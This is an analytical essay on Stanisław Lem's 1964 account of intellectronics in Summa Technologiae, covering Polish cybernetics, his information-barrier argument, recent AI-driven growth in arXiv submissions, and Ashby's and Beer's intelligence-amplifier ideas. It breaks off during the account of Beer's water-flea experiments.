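# Intellectronics: Stanisław Lem's 1964 account of machines more intelligent than people

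## What was intellectronics, and where did it come from?

Intellectronics is the building of devices that do intellectual work, up to the level of the human mind and beyond it. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) coined the word when nobody had the technology. He devoted a chapter to the subject in *Summa Technologiae*, a treatise on the future of technology that he wrote in 1963 and published in Kraków in 1964. (Joanna Zylinska's 2013 English translation spells it "intelectronics".) Readers outside Poland mostly know Lem as a novelist, the author of *Solaris* (1961), but he had studied medicine and also wrote non-fiction. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*, he published seventeen books in the dozen years after Poland's political thaw of 1956, and the *Summa* is the key to his fiction.

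Lem wanted such devices to help people master systems of any degree of complexity. In the section "Several Naïve Questions", he argues that people cannot take on nature's complexity unaided, so they will have to build a series of intermediaries between themselves and nature, each a stronger amplifier of the intellect than the last. These machines would in some sense be cleverer than their designers, but they would not have to resemble people. In "Scientific Myths", Lem compares the dream of an artificial human being with the alchemists' dream of gold. Nuclear physicists can turn mercury into gold but have no reason to, and he expects that engineers will one day be able to copy a living brain exactly but will have no reason to do so.

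The title of *Summa Technologiae* copies that of Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, the medieval compendium of theology, and the book covers nearly as wide a range. The first of its eight chapters is about the hazards of prediction, and the second compares biological and technological evolution. In the third, Lem looks for other civilisations in the universe, since we might learn something about our own fate from theirs. The fourth covers intellectronics. The last four cover the imitation of natural processes in general, artificial experience that a person could not tell from the real thing (Lem's "phantomatics", now called virtual reality), the growing of knowledge and the construction of whole artificial worlds, and the redesign of the human body.

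### Feedback, homeostats and black boxes

Lem took his vocabulary from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded with a 1948 book. Wiener had worked on anti-aircraft guns for part of the war. A shell takes time to reach a high-flying aircraft, so the gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be, and Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted the gun to correct its own aim by feedback. In a feedback system, the result of an action returns to the device and changes what it does next. The classic example is the regulator on a steam engine, whose spinning weights swing outwards and close the steam valve a little when the engine runs too fast. When the engine slows, the weights drop and the valve opens. This is negative feedback, because the correction works against the deviation. Positive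 feedback amplifies the deviation, as when every new bacterium in a colony adds to the number that can divide.

Feedback can also go wrong if the corrections are too strong or come too late. The machine overshoots, then overshoots the other way as it corrects, and may shake itself to pieces. *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* ("The cybernetic adventures of Stanisław Lem"; Ziemian, 2025), a talk by a self-described amateur, retells Wiener's story of how he and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness produced such behaviour. Rosenblueth named intention tremor, in which a patient's hand shakes as it reaches for something. If a gun mount and a nervous system could have the same fault, perhaps one theory could cover both.

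Homeostasis means keeping some quantity within limits, through negative feedback, while the surroundings keep disturbing it. One of Lem's examples is body temperature. People sweat when they overheat and shiver when they are cold, so the temperature of their blood hardly changes. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine to imitate this and called it the homeostat. It had four linked units, each with a magnetic needle whose movements disturbed the others. If a needle swung outside its permitted range, a switch kept changing that unit's connections at random until the whole set came to rest. The machine thus found the right connections by trial and error, without Ashby working them out beforehand. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a monograph on Lem's two main works of ideas, calls the homeostat the first practical success of cybernetics. Lem used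 the word much more broadly. In the *Summa*, brains, factories and civilisations are all homeostats, and technology is the means by which human beings keep their conditions of life steady.

A black box is a device that its users know only by what goes in and what comes out. In the section of that name, Lem begins with the lift and the television set, which most people operate without understanding. Some people do understand them, so society as a whole still knows how its machines work. Lem then considers a machine that nobody understands, not even its designer, who knows only that the right outputs follow the inputs. He thinks this is less outlandish than it sounds because everyone already uses such a device, the brain, which moves the body perfectly well although its owner has no idea how. He also borrowed Ashby's idea of an intelligence amplifier, a machine that would multiply mental power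 as a crane multiplies muscle power.

### A banned science and an official one

Lem encountered cybernetics before it was respectable in Poland. From 1948 to 1950 he took part in Mieczysław Choynowski's seminar on the study of science for junior staff of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Choynowski wrote to research institutions in the United States and Canada asking for books, and Wiener's *Cybernetics* was among those Lem found at the seminar. Lem could not yet read English, so he learned it from these books with a dictionary. In an interview that Majewski quotes, he compared himself to Champollion deciphering hieroglyphs.

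The official line on cybernetics was hostile. A *Short Dictionary of Philosophy*, published in Warsaw in 1955, described it as "a reactionary pseudoscience" directed against dialectical materialism and the scientific study of society. In 1954 a philosophical journal had printed a set of dialogues between a well-meaning supporter of cybernetics and a Marxist critic. By the end, the supporter calls himself an ex-follower. Around 1951 Lem met in a café with a committee deciding whether to publish his novel *The Magellan Nebula*, and was accused of smuggling cybernetics into a book for teenagers. He had tried to hide it under the invented name "mechaneuristics".

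After 1956 the line reversed, in Moscow and then in Warsaw. The logician Henryk Greniewski, one of the three men who had written the dialogues with the repentant supporter, published a non-mathematical introduction to cybernetics in 1959. Wiener's popular book on cybernetics and society, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, came out in Polish in 1960 and Ashby's *Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1961. In 1962 the country acquired a Polish Society of Cybernetics with the economist Oskar Lange as its chairman, and Lange brought out a treatise that recast Marxist laws of social development in cybernetic terms. A supposed weapon against Marxism had become a tool for it within seven years. (Wiener's founding book of 1948 had to wait for a Polish edition until 1971.)

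So Lem wrote the *Summa* at a moment of official favour, but Majewski insists on placing him outside Polish cybernetics altogether. His main evidence is that Lem's works never mention Polish cyberneticists, even by name. Lem had also read Wiener and Ashby in the original, years before the translations, and published his own first book on the subject before the Polish school had properly formed. This evidence is persuasive about what Lem read and cited but weaker on whom he knew, because he was sparing with explanations and may have talked with Polish cyberneticists without citing them. Ziemian points out that almost no one has studied his dealings with them after 1950, probably because scholars assumed that he learned everything from English and Russian authors.

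### *Dialogi*, the first attempt

That first book was *Dialogi* ("Dialogues"), which Lem wrote between 1954 and 1956 and published in 1957. He borrowed the form and the two speakers from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. Philonous mostly instructs, and Hylas mostly objects. In the first six of the eight conversations, they discuss minds and machines, including whether an atom-by-atom copy of a dead man would be the same man and whether a network of artificial elements could be conscious. In the sixth, Philonous describes transferring a human mind to an artificial brain built for the purpose, which might be many times more effective than the biological one. When Hylas worries that cleverer machines would come to dominate people, Philonous warns against crediting machines with omnipotence.

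One exchange between Hylas and Philonous matters for everything Lem later wrote about machines that nobody understands. Hylas suspects that cybernetics only restates the old doctrine that living things are clockwork. Philonous answers that a clock has no history. You can take it apart and put it back together, and it will run as before. If you know the forces on it, you can predict where each part will be tomorrow. A network that learns is different because its past experience has changed it.

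In the seventh dialogue Lem applies feedback to society, most clearly in his account of central planning. Decisions gradually move up to the centre, so news of a shortage has to travel there and the order that answers it has to travel back. As more feedback loops run through the same few people, they receive more information than they can handle, so they add offices, and each office adds delay. Demand has changed by the time supply responds. The late corrections make the whole system oscillate, which is the same fault Wiener met in his guns. Lem compares such a state to an organism that has to regulate its own heartbeat and blood chemistry by conscious effort.

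Lem hoped to offer a remedy as well as a diagnosis. Philonous sketches a social system without harmful delays, and by the last dialogue Lem is confident that science can design the best form of society, although Philonous concedes that a cybernetic sociology does not exist yet and cannot until its mathematics has developed. Wiener had already advised against the attempt. When the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to turn to social problems, he declined, because social scientists disturb what they observe and because society changes too fast to yield long runs of comparable data. Majewski finds that Lem adopted Wiener's optimism about knowledge and ignored his warnings. As an example of where the programme could lead, Majewski cites the Polish writer Józef Kossecki, who in 1974 explained the eighteenth-century partitions of Poland by the weakness of the nobility as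 the nation's "homeostat", a technical term that adds nothing to the explanation. Majewski admits that the seventh dialogue can look worryingly similar, and defends Lem partly by noting that he avoided specific historical examples. That is an odd defence, since a theory without examples is harder to test. The account of delay is more convincing than the rest because it describes a mechanism that one could look for.

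Hardly anyone noticed the book. Majewski counts a short notice, a summary and one review, in the party newspaper *Trybuna Ludu*, whose critic found Philonous's long speeches boring and pointless. Greniewski was the only cyberneticist who mentioned it. Lem didn't explain the basic terms, which were new to most readers. Cybernetics had also only recently become acceptable, so a reviewer who liked the book more might have kept quiet. Lem later thought he had written it too early and with too much faith in cybernetics. The *Summa* at least drew a serious reply from the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski.

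### A guidebook and two evolutions

In a later note on the *Summa*, Lem says that he wrote about what could happen, not what would, and compares himself to the author of a climbing guide to the Alps, who does not claim that every climber must reach every peak. He gives reasons for this caution in the opening chapter, "Dilemmas". In 1948 the physicist Patrick Blackett, a founder of operational research, forecast how atomic weapons would develop up to 1960, and wrongly thought they would stay in the kiloton range because no target would be worth a megaton. Forecasters tend to extrapolate from the latest invention, as people did in the nineteenth century when they drew skies full of balloons. They also tend to expect a clear resolution. Someone in the 1930s who heard that two hostile blocs would one day each be able to annihilate the other would have predicted either annihilation or disarmament,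 but by 1963 neither had happened.

The guidebook comparison does not fit the whole work equally well, however, because on machine intelligence, at least, Lem was forecasting. At the start of the chapter on intellectronics, he says that its predictions rest on thoroughly researched facts and are many times more plausible than what he has just written about alien civilisations. In the same later note, he admits he was wrong to assume that artificial intelligence would arrive soon, which he could not have been if he had only described it as a possibility.

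Lem starts from an analogy between technology and biological evolution. Evolution, he says, is the only process we can observe that has improved the regulation of very complex systems without human intervention, so anyone who wants to know where technology might go should study it. Nobody planned the overall direction of either, and Lem finds many other likenesses in the section "Similarities". A new form begins as a poor copy of an old one. The first amphibians looked like fish and the first motor car looked like a coach without a horse, and neither was much good at its new way of getting about. A successful form quickly branches into specialised varieties, as the car did into the bus, the fire engine and the tank. Threatened lines grow huge before they die out, and Lem's examples are the great dinosaurs and the last airships. Both processes also produce useless ornament, since buyers' taste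 put fins on cars much as sexual selection put the tail on the peacock.

The differences between evolution and engineering matter more to Lem's argument. Evolution cannot halt a faulty design and start again, as an engineer can, so each change in a species has to be useful immediately. Evolution also works only by trial and error. Engineers once worked in much the same way, and built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, but a theory lets them skip many of the trials. The Germans found the shape of the V2 rocket by testing model after model in a wind tunnel; the right formula would have made the models unnecessary. Living matter is still far more versatile than human technology, however. A single basic type of cell serves for a muscle, a leaf and a brain, while a human tool usually copies one movement of the hand. Lem wanted engineers to match the technology of life and then surpass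 it.

Whether engineers can repeat evolution's success depends on how likely life was to arise, which Lem discusses in a few pages under "Differences". He calculates that even an Earth of five times the radius, made entirely of protein solution, would not have had enough material to produce by chance the necessary enzymes, the proteins that steer the chemistry of a cell. If complex self-regulating systems arise only through luck of that order, trying to engineer them is hopeless. Lem answers that life did not depend on such luck, because matter that can settle into many kinds of equilibrium tends to organise itself step by step. On this view, life is one instance of something common in the universe. He offers the simple self-organising systems of his own day as intermediate links between machines and organisms. They are suggestive, but they were very far from a cell, and he asserts the general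 rule more than he shows it. The analogy needs that rule, because without it evolution's success is little evidence about an engineer's chances of repeating it.

A more modest argument survives the objection. Brains exist, and they came into being without anyone understanding them, so a regulator that complex is possible, and so is a way of producing one without a blueprint. The remaining difficulty is time, since evolution took more than two billion years to arrive at its solutions. In "Scientific Myths" Lem gives cybernetics a hundred years, or perhaps a thousand, to catch up, but offers no calculation for either figure. In "The Black Box" he concedes that a technical evolution modeled on nature's would take at least hundreds of thousands of years, and that nobody knows whether to start a faster one with living or nonliving material.

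## Why did Lem think science would need machines more intelligent than scientists?

Lem expected science to run out of scientists, and he believed every good way out of the resulting crisis would require machines that did not exist yet. He puts the turning point thirty to seventy years away, between about 1994 and 2034. He makes the case in the first three sections of the chapter on intellectronics, "Return to Earth", "A Megabyte Bomb" and "The Big Game".

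### A channel made of people

In cybernetics, a channel is anything that carries information, and it can carry only so much at a time. Lem treats science as the channel through which a civilisation learns about the world. When there is more to carry, the civilisation has to widen the channel by recruiting scientists. Their discoveries raise new questions, which require more scientists. This is positive feedback, so science grows exponentially until there are no more people to recruit. Lem calls that point the information barrier, or the "megabyte bomb".

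Lem attributes the barrier to a lack of new scientists: "There will be no more prospective scientists." Some readers have instead taken it for a limit of the human brain. Afflictor's *Our Society Will Approach an 'Information Barrier'* quotes an essay that describes it as the point beyond which our brains can no longer interpret the deluge of information.

At the barrier, science would still grow, but no faster than the population. Lem considers whether good planning could make up for this by keeping the main fields fully staffed, but he argues that nobody knows in advance which fields those are. Scientists discovered X-rays and penicillin by accident, so science has to investigate whatever it can. He pictures researchers as a line of people advancing into a space that keeps getting wider. While recruits keep joining, the gaps between people stay the same, but once recruits stop joining,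 the gaps widen and the line misses more.

He also thinks a civilisation cannot safely let discovery slow down, because it has to learn how to use its next source of energy before it exhausts the present one. Physicists worked out atomic power while coal and oil were still plentiful, and Lem doubts anyone would have had it by the mid-twentieth century if those fuels had run out at the end of the nineteenth.

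Lem uses a lottery to argue that a society should not choose which research to drop. A million tickets include a thousand winners. A group that buys every ticket gets every prize, but a group that buys only half may get none. The arithmetic is badly misleading, because half a million tickets bought at random would nearly always include between 450 and 550 winners, and the chance of getting none is about one in 2<sup>1000</sup>. On those numbers, a society that halved its research would suffer a bad but predictable loss of about half its discoveries.

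The lottery argument is stronger if the society has to buy its tickets in blocks, because the winning tickets may be concentrated in a block it didn't buy. Lem seems to intend this when he writes of excluding whole areas of research. He adds in "The Big Game" that fields contribute to one another, so cutting a minor one can damage those the planners meant to protect. That is probably his best reason against cutting fields, and it doesn't depend on the lottery analogy.

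### Price's curves and Lem's arithmetic

Most of Lem's growth figures seem to come from Derek de Solla Price, a British-born physicist who became a historian of science. Marchant (2010), in *The father of scientometrics*, describes how Price got hold of a full set of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in Singapore in the late 1940s and read it in bed, starting from 1665. He stacked the finished volumes by date, in piles that covered the same number of decades, and each pile was twice as tall as the one before.

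Lem's notes cite Price's *Science Since Babylon* (1961). According to passages quoted on The Portal Wiki's page for the book, the number of journals had doubled about every fifteen years since the mid-seventeenth century, or grown tenfold every fifty years. Lem uses the same fifteen-year figure. He also says the number of scientists doubles every ten years. Price gives that rate for science in America, but Lem applies it to the world. Lem gives no source for his claim that discoveries double only every thirty years, and he does not explain how to count a discovery.

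Lem only partly spells out what the last two rates imply. After *t* years, the number of scientists has grown by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/10</sup> and the number of discoveries by 2<sup>*t*/30</sup>, so discoveries per scientist have changed by a factor of 2<sup>−*t*/15</sup>. Over thirty years, scientists increase eightfold, discoveries double, and each scientist makes a quarter as many as before. Discoveries therefore grow only as the cube root of the number of scientists. In the 1960s world population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, which doubles it in 35 years. If the number of scientists could grow no faster than that and the cube-root relation still held, discoveries would take about a century to double.

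Lem's other calculations are less careful. He says there are about 100,000 scientific journals and will be a million in 2000 if the pace does not change. But if the number doubles every fifteen years, 100,000 journals in 1964 would become only about 530,000 by 2000 and reach a million around 2014. His forecast would be right if the 100,000 were the figure for 1950, so he may have read both numbers off Price's line without noticing the dates.

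The figure of 100,000 journals is also doubtful. Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* explains that Price's graph shows how many journals had been founded by each date, including those that had since closed. Lem took it for the number in existence. In a 1965 article quoted in *In Truth, The 'Flood' Of Scientific Literature Is Only A Myth*, Price wrote of an "alleged 35,000 journals now current" and suspected that a very large fraction of them were mere background noise.

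Lem's least accurate claim is that, at the current pace, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. *The growth and number of journals* (Mabe, 2003) cites UNESCO surveys that found five to six million researchers in the world. Even if there had already been five million in 1964, their number would have had to double more than nine times to match that year's population, which would take over ninety years at Lem's rate. Price made the safer claim that "another couple of centuries" of normal growth would produce dozens of scientists for every man, woman, child and dog.

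These mistakes change the date of the barrier but not the reasoning, since nothing can double for ever in a finite population. Price and Lem agreed on that. Price warned against looking for too many "palliatives for an incurable process" and thought society should not sacrifice everything else for one or two more doublings of science, whereas Lem looked for a way past the barrier.

### Win, draw or defeat

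In "The Big Game" Lem treats the crisis as a game between a civilisation and Nature, with three possible outcomes. A civilisation is defeated if it never gets past the barrier. It can no longer study everything, so it concentrates on a few subjects, then has to drop more as these run short of researchers. A civilisation that is short of energy might give up astronomy as a luxury. Another might learn to survive disturbances in its star but succumb to an epidemic, and another might stop studying its own history. Lem calls this "speciation", because civilisations that made different choices would drift apart like biological species. The choices become harder to reverse over time, and their results may not appear for hundreds of years. People would also lose freedom, since a society short of researchers might restrict births or tell its members which professions to enter. Lem imagines such a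 society going through centuries of rises and falls rather than collapsing.

In a draw, the civilisation encloses itself in an artificial world inside the natural one. This world shuts out the surplus of information and supplies information of another kind. Lem calls this "encystment". It requires an energy supply that lasts millions of years, and an outside observer could not see that anything was happening. This helps Lem explain why astronomers see no trace of other civilisations, a question he raises in his previous chapter. He insists that such an enclosure, unlike a perpetual motion machine, breaks no law of nature.

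To win, a civilisation has to be able to create channels of any capacity. Lem rejects the most obvious solution, an "army of artificial scientists", because machines that did the work of human researchers would reinforce science without changing how it works. Their number cannot grow without limit either, so they would only postpone the crisis.

The reason Lem gives is weak. A thousandfold larger workforce amounts to ten doublings, which would take a century at his rate, and most people would gladly accept a postponement that long. His growth figures provide a better reason. If discoveries grow as the cube root of the number of researchers, a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality will make only ten times as many discoveries. To do much better, a civilisation has to get more discoveries from the same effort, and more intelligence might make that possible. The right formula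 can replace most of the experiments, as in Lem's example of the V2. Lem does not put the argument this way, but it explains why he wanted machines that surpass scientists rather than just match them.

Lem names two ways to win. One is to build ever stronger intelligence amplifiers, which would at first help scientists and soon surpass them. The other is information farming, which would extract knowledge from nature without any brain, human or electronic, working it out. He is inconsistent about the two, first presenting both as forms of victory and then, a few sentences later, calling the farm the only idea that could break through the barrier. He may have suspected that amplifiers are limited too. In a note to a later chapter, he admits that some law of nature, comparable to the one that limits the speed of light, might get in the way of building them.

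Lem's timetable is also awkward, because he expected the barrier within seventy years at most but allowed cybernetics a hundred years, or perhaps a thousand, to catch up with evolution. His partial answer is that theory always runs ahead of industry, so unused discoveries could keep technology growing for another hundred years or so after science slowed down. That would be enough time if cybernetics needed only a century, but far too little if it needed a thousand years.

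### What happened after 1964

Lem's forecast of a million journals did not come true. Mabe extrapolated from the titles in a large citation index and estimated that there were about 16,000 in 2001, some sixty times fewer. Much of that gap comes from differences in what Lem and Mabe counted. Price's figure of 35,000 for 1965 is already more than twice Mabe's for 2001, so the two can't be compared to work out a rate of growth.

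Science kept growing, however. Price had predicted that the exponential curve would flatten and bring a "scientific doomsday", with economic effects as bad as another Great Depression. In *The Scientization of Science*, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) reply that this has obviously not happened, since each year still brings significantly more articles in a rising number of journals. Medical research grew more slowly than Price's curve for a while, but it did not level off. Medline, an index of the field, added nearly a quarter of a million articles in 1975 and half a million in 2000, so its yearly intake doubled in 25 years, while Price's curve doubles every 15. The next such increase took only ten years.

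Science did not run out of people either. The five or six million researchers in Mabe's article were about one person in a thousand. Their number presumably depends on how many a society is willing to train and pay, and that limit comes long before the one Lem calculated. His argument would work in much the same way with this lower limit, because a government that cannot afford more scientists faces the same choice about what to drop.

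Lem's claim that each scientist achieves less as science grows has held up better. Marchant reports Samuel Arbesman's finding that discoveries become exponentially harder to make. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that research productivity in the United States halves about every thirteen years. Lem's figures imply fifteen years. The two numbers are close partly by luck, because the economists measured economic growth per unit of research effort while Lem counted discoveries. Still, both show a decline fast enough to matter within one career.

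### More papers than people can check

By 2026 something like the army of artificial scientists had begun to arrive and was visibly affecting the volume of research. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58 per cent of researchers worldwide used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. They argue that academic careers reward speed and volume, which makes such tools attractive whether or not they improve the work.

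The clearest numbers come from arXiv, the largest server where researchers post papers before peer review. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took nearly eight years and the second took two. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those last two years, doubling about every nine months.

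The number of volunteers who screen the papers did not grow at that rate. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, and from 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap and explains that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. The rule does not cap how many people can submit, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the October total at about 42,000, higher than September's.

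This is a kind of information barrier, but in a different place from Lem's. He measured the capacity of science by the number of people doing research. Results also have to pass through people who check them and reach people who can use them, and producing results faster does not increase how many those people can handle. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month, when the amount of science being done should determine it. That describes the rule fairly, but submissions are a poor measure of how much science people are doing. 闻乐 (2026) reports that arXiv complained of thin, narrow papers and of "salami papers", in which authors slice one study into several. Slicing raises the number of papers without adding knowledge. Lem made the same distinction when he wrote that discoveries are only a fraction of the information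 that science produces.

Lem even foresaw a remedy like arXiv's. In a long note to the chapter on growing knowledge, he describes a world in which repeating an experiment is cheaper than finding out whether someone has already done it. He expects journals to tighten their standards, and thinks scientists may come to see publishing banal work as a breach of professional ethics. He would prefer a machine librarian that sent each result to the people who need it. Counting citations or keywords would not be enough, because the machine would have to understand what it sorted, and it would then be a better specialist than all the researchers put together.

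Ideas that depend on experiments also have to wait for laboratory tests. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that testing by experiment remains slow and expensive.

This bottleneck supports Lem's view that more researchers of the same kind would not be enough, but it gives less support to his remedy of more intelligent machines. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does nearly every scientific task on a computer better, faster and more cheaply than people. The limits that it says would remain include choosing what to pursue, gathering physical evidence, and establishing trust in the results. A more intelligent machine could help with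 the choice, since better hypotheses mean fewer wasted experiments, but it could not make a cell culture grow faster.

How much intelligence alone can achieve therefore depends on the field. In mathematics and parts of computer science, the whole cycle of guessing and checking can run on a computer, and proof-checking languages such as Lean have made checking easier. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, and that others will follow as researchers find ways to check results faster. In medicine, one proposal is to have AI read patients' records and match patients to clinical trials, which would shorten recruitment but not the trial itself.

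## How could anyone build a machine cleverer than its builder?

The intelligence amplifier was the more conventional of the two ways Lem saw to get past the information barrier. Ashby set out the idea in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", a chapter that the online bibliography *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* lists under *Automata Studies* (1956), a collection edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. He also sketched it in the last pages of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the book Lem cites.

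### Problem solving as selection

Ashby begins by claiming that solving a problem is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of picking the right item from a set. Someone who works out how many apples John has in his sack picks one number from all the possible numbers, and a child who names an object in an intelligence test picks one word from all the available words. Ashby thought that if a black box kept picking correctly on hard problems, people could hardly deny that it behaved like something highly intelligent.

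He measures selection in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking one card from a pack of 52 takes log<sub>2</sub> 52, or about 5.7 bits.

A machine that selects needs a source of possibilities and a test. The source can be very crude. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news report on the chapter, quotes Ashby repeating the remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". The sequence will also contain all the wrong answers, so the test has to pick out the right ones. Ashby imagined one part of a machine rejecting whatever another part produced until something passed. His homeostat worked this way, changing its connections until the needles settled.

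Suppose someone wants to open a lock with six dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. The lock has a million settings, so selecting the right one takes about 20 bits of information. The builder does not know the combination but can make a machine that tries every setting in turn and stops when the bolt slides. Picking that machine from a catalogue of eight would take only three bits. The lock supplies the 20 bits that the builder lacked, because each time the machine tries a setting, the bolt either slides or stays put.

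This is how a selector can exceed its designer, who has to supply a way of selecting but not the selections themselves. Ashby's example is a water bath whose owner has to correct its temperature, up or down, 100 times a day, which amounts to 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gets back about 36 times as much selection in a year as he put in. The thermostat takes the extra information directly from the water. Ashby compares this with a crane, where the fuel supplies nearly all the power for the lift and the driver's arm almost none. He adds that the higher animals have long worked the same way. Their genes cannot specify an adult brain in detail, but they can specify a young brain that learns the rest from its surroundings.

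Ashby saw no reason to stop at two stages. A machine might build another machine, and I. J. Good later derived his "intelligence explosion" from this step. Ashby himself asked whether people could build a regulator of much more than human capacity to deal with society's ills.

In *What is an intelligent machine?*, a summary that reappeared online in 2018, he also says that neither a person nor a computer can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. No machine, however clever, could work out the combination of a lock without receiving information from it.

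Time is another limit. At one setting a second, the lock machine might need eleven and a half days. If each dial clicked at its correct digit, the machine would need at most sixty settings, which would take a minute. Ashby makes the same point with a search for one atom in the visible universe, which he treats as one choice from about 10<sup>73</sup>. Checking a million atoms a second would take more than 10<sup>57</sup> centuries. Repeatedly asking which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would take about 242 questions, or four minutes at one a second.

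The method is fast only when a problem can be split into parts, or when a partly right answer gives some sign of being partly right. Ashby thought most systems on Earth can be split this way. Without either kind of help, random generation would produce a particular sentence of a hundred letters and spaces about once in 10<sup>143</sup> tries.

Bits also measure how much a machine selects, not how hard the selections are. The thermostat makes 36,500 correct choices, but every one is trivial. Ashby shows convincingly that a machine can do more selecting than its maker put into it. Building a machine cleverer than its maker also requires a test that is easier to write than the answer is to find. Such a test is simple to find for a lock but much harder for the ills of society, because people disagree about what would count as a cure.

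### An intelligence quotient of 10,000

In the section "The Intelligence Amplifier", Lem takes the average intelligence quotient (IQ) to be between 100 and 110, and supposes that an industrial machine makes its operator about a hundred times as powerful. An equally strong amplifier of the mind would therefore have an IQ of 10,000. He considers such an amplifier no less possible than a machine a hundred times as strong as a person.

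An IQ of 10,000 has no defined meaning on a modern intelligence test. Testers set the average at 100 and score everyone else by their distance from it. The standard deviation is usually 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A score of 10,000 would be (10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660 standard deviations above the mean. Even if scores followed the bell curve at the extremes, the highest among eight billion people would be only about 195. An older definition divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. It doesn't give the score a meaning either, because a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have to do as well as a typical thousand-year-old.

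IQ also can't be multiplied the way mechanical power can, because it has no true zero. A person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. Taken literally, the comparison with muscle power gives Lem less than he wants. A machine with a hundred times a worker's power does the work of a hundred workers, so a mental amplifier of that kind would do the thinking of a hundred average people. Lem had just rejected that sort of reinforcement in "The Big Game".

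Lem's argument does not depend on the number. He observed that people differ in intelligence no more than they differ in physical fitness, and that even the rarest scores stop at about 190. Engineers had long since built machines stronger than any person, and he saw no reason why exceeding human intelligence should be harder. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes a later passage in which Lem calls man "a rather ordinary intelligent being", because evolution formed him by selecting on relatively few parameters. That is a fair reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show by how much. A testable claim would specify which problems a machine can solve, how fast, and how many people would be needed to do the same.

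### Jumping the ditch

Lem argues that a designer could build a machine "cleverer than him" by making a black box out of parts that nobody understands and judging it by its results. The task seems as hopeless as lifting yourself off the ground by your own hair, because if the designer writes out a plan of action for the machine, the plan already limits the machine's intelligence. Lem calls this paradox an illusion that arises only if the designer insists on a mathematical theory of the machine before building it.

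Lem illustrates the change of method with the example of jumping over a ditch. An ordinary engineer would refuse to jump until he had measured gravity and his own muscle strength and worked out how his body would move. A cyberneticist of the unorthodox school just jumps, and if he reaches the other side, he has solved the problem. Lem says that the jumper's brain has done the necessary mathematics, although the jumper could not write it down, because the parts of the brain that handle symbols are not the parts that control the jump. He wants the amplifier to work in the same "naïve" way, turning inputs into solutions without putting anything into words or formulas, and without anyone knowing how it did so.

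Judging by results works well for the jumper, because anyone can see whether he got across the ditch, and he has probably practised on smaller ones. It works less well when bad results take years to appear, or when only an expert can recognise a good one. Lem's amplifier is meant to surpass the experts, so they would often be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a plausible mistake just by reading it. They could still test its predictions, but they would be back to waiting for laboratory experiments.

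Lem wants such obscure parts because, as he says in "The Black Box", only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system. This follows Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs at least as much variety in its own states as there is in the disturbances it has to counter. A designer who had to specify every response would soon run out of time and ideas, but complex material would already have most of the variety needed.

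Lem goes too far when he says that nobody can program a black box with an algorithm, by which he means a ready-made procedure that foresees every step. He argues that very complex systems have no algorithm because a society that meets the same situation twice may behave differently the second time. But a society remembers the first time, so the second situation is not the same. A machine with a memory can also respond differently the second time while following fixed rules.

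A written program also doesn't always limit a machine to what its programmer knows. The programmer could understand every line of the lock machine's program, and the machine would still find a combination the programmer did not know. The program determines how the machine searches, which limits what it can find in a reasonable time, but this limit is much looser than the one Lem's paradox requires.

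### Water fleas, a pond and an ear

Lem knows that his proposal will sound like theatre of the absurd, so he gives examples. An experimenter puts a little powdered iron into an aquarium of ciliates, single-celled organisms that swim by beating tiny hairs. The ciliates swallow the iron with their food, and a magnetic field outside the tank then affects how they move. The field's strength is the input and the colony's behaviour is the output. Lem writes "It has been done!" but doesn't say by whom. He also suggests running a current through chemical solutions. Substances that settle out would change how well the solution conducts, which could amplify a signal.

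These examples seem to come from the work of two British cyberneticists, Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask. Lem's notes cite a paper by Pask, and he discusses Beer's plans for a steel mill later in the chapter. Beer did operations research for United Steel and wanted to give an automatic factory a brain. According to Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Beer ruled out electronics because someone would have to design the circuits in detail, which would limit their variety. He looked for living material instead.

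Beer had some success with children. In 1956 he set up a game in which coloured lights responded to each move, and the children solved simultaneous equations without knowing it. He then tried mice, with cheese as the reward. His iron-eaters were *Daphnia*, or water fleas, small freshwater crustaceans and not ciliates. He put iron filings in their tank and used electromagnets to influence the colony. But the animals did not eat all the filings, and the loose magnets that built up in the water eventually disrupted their behaviour.

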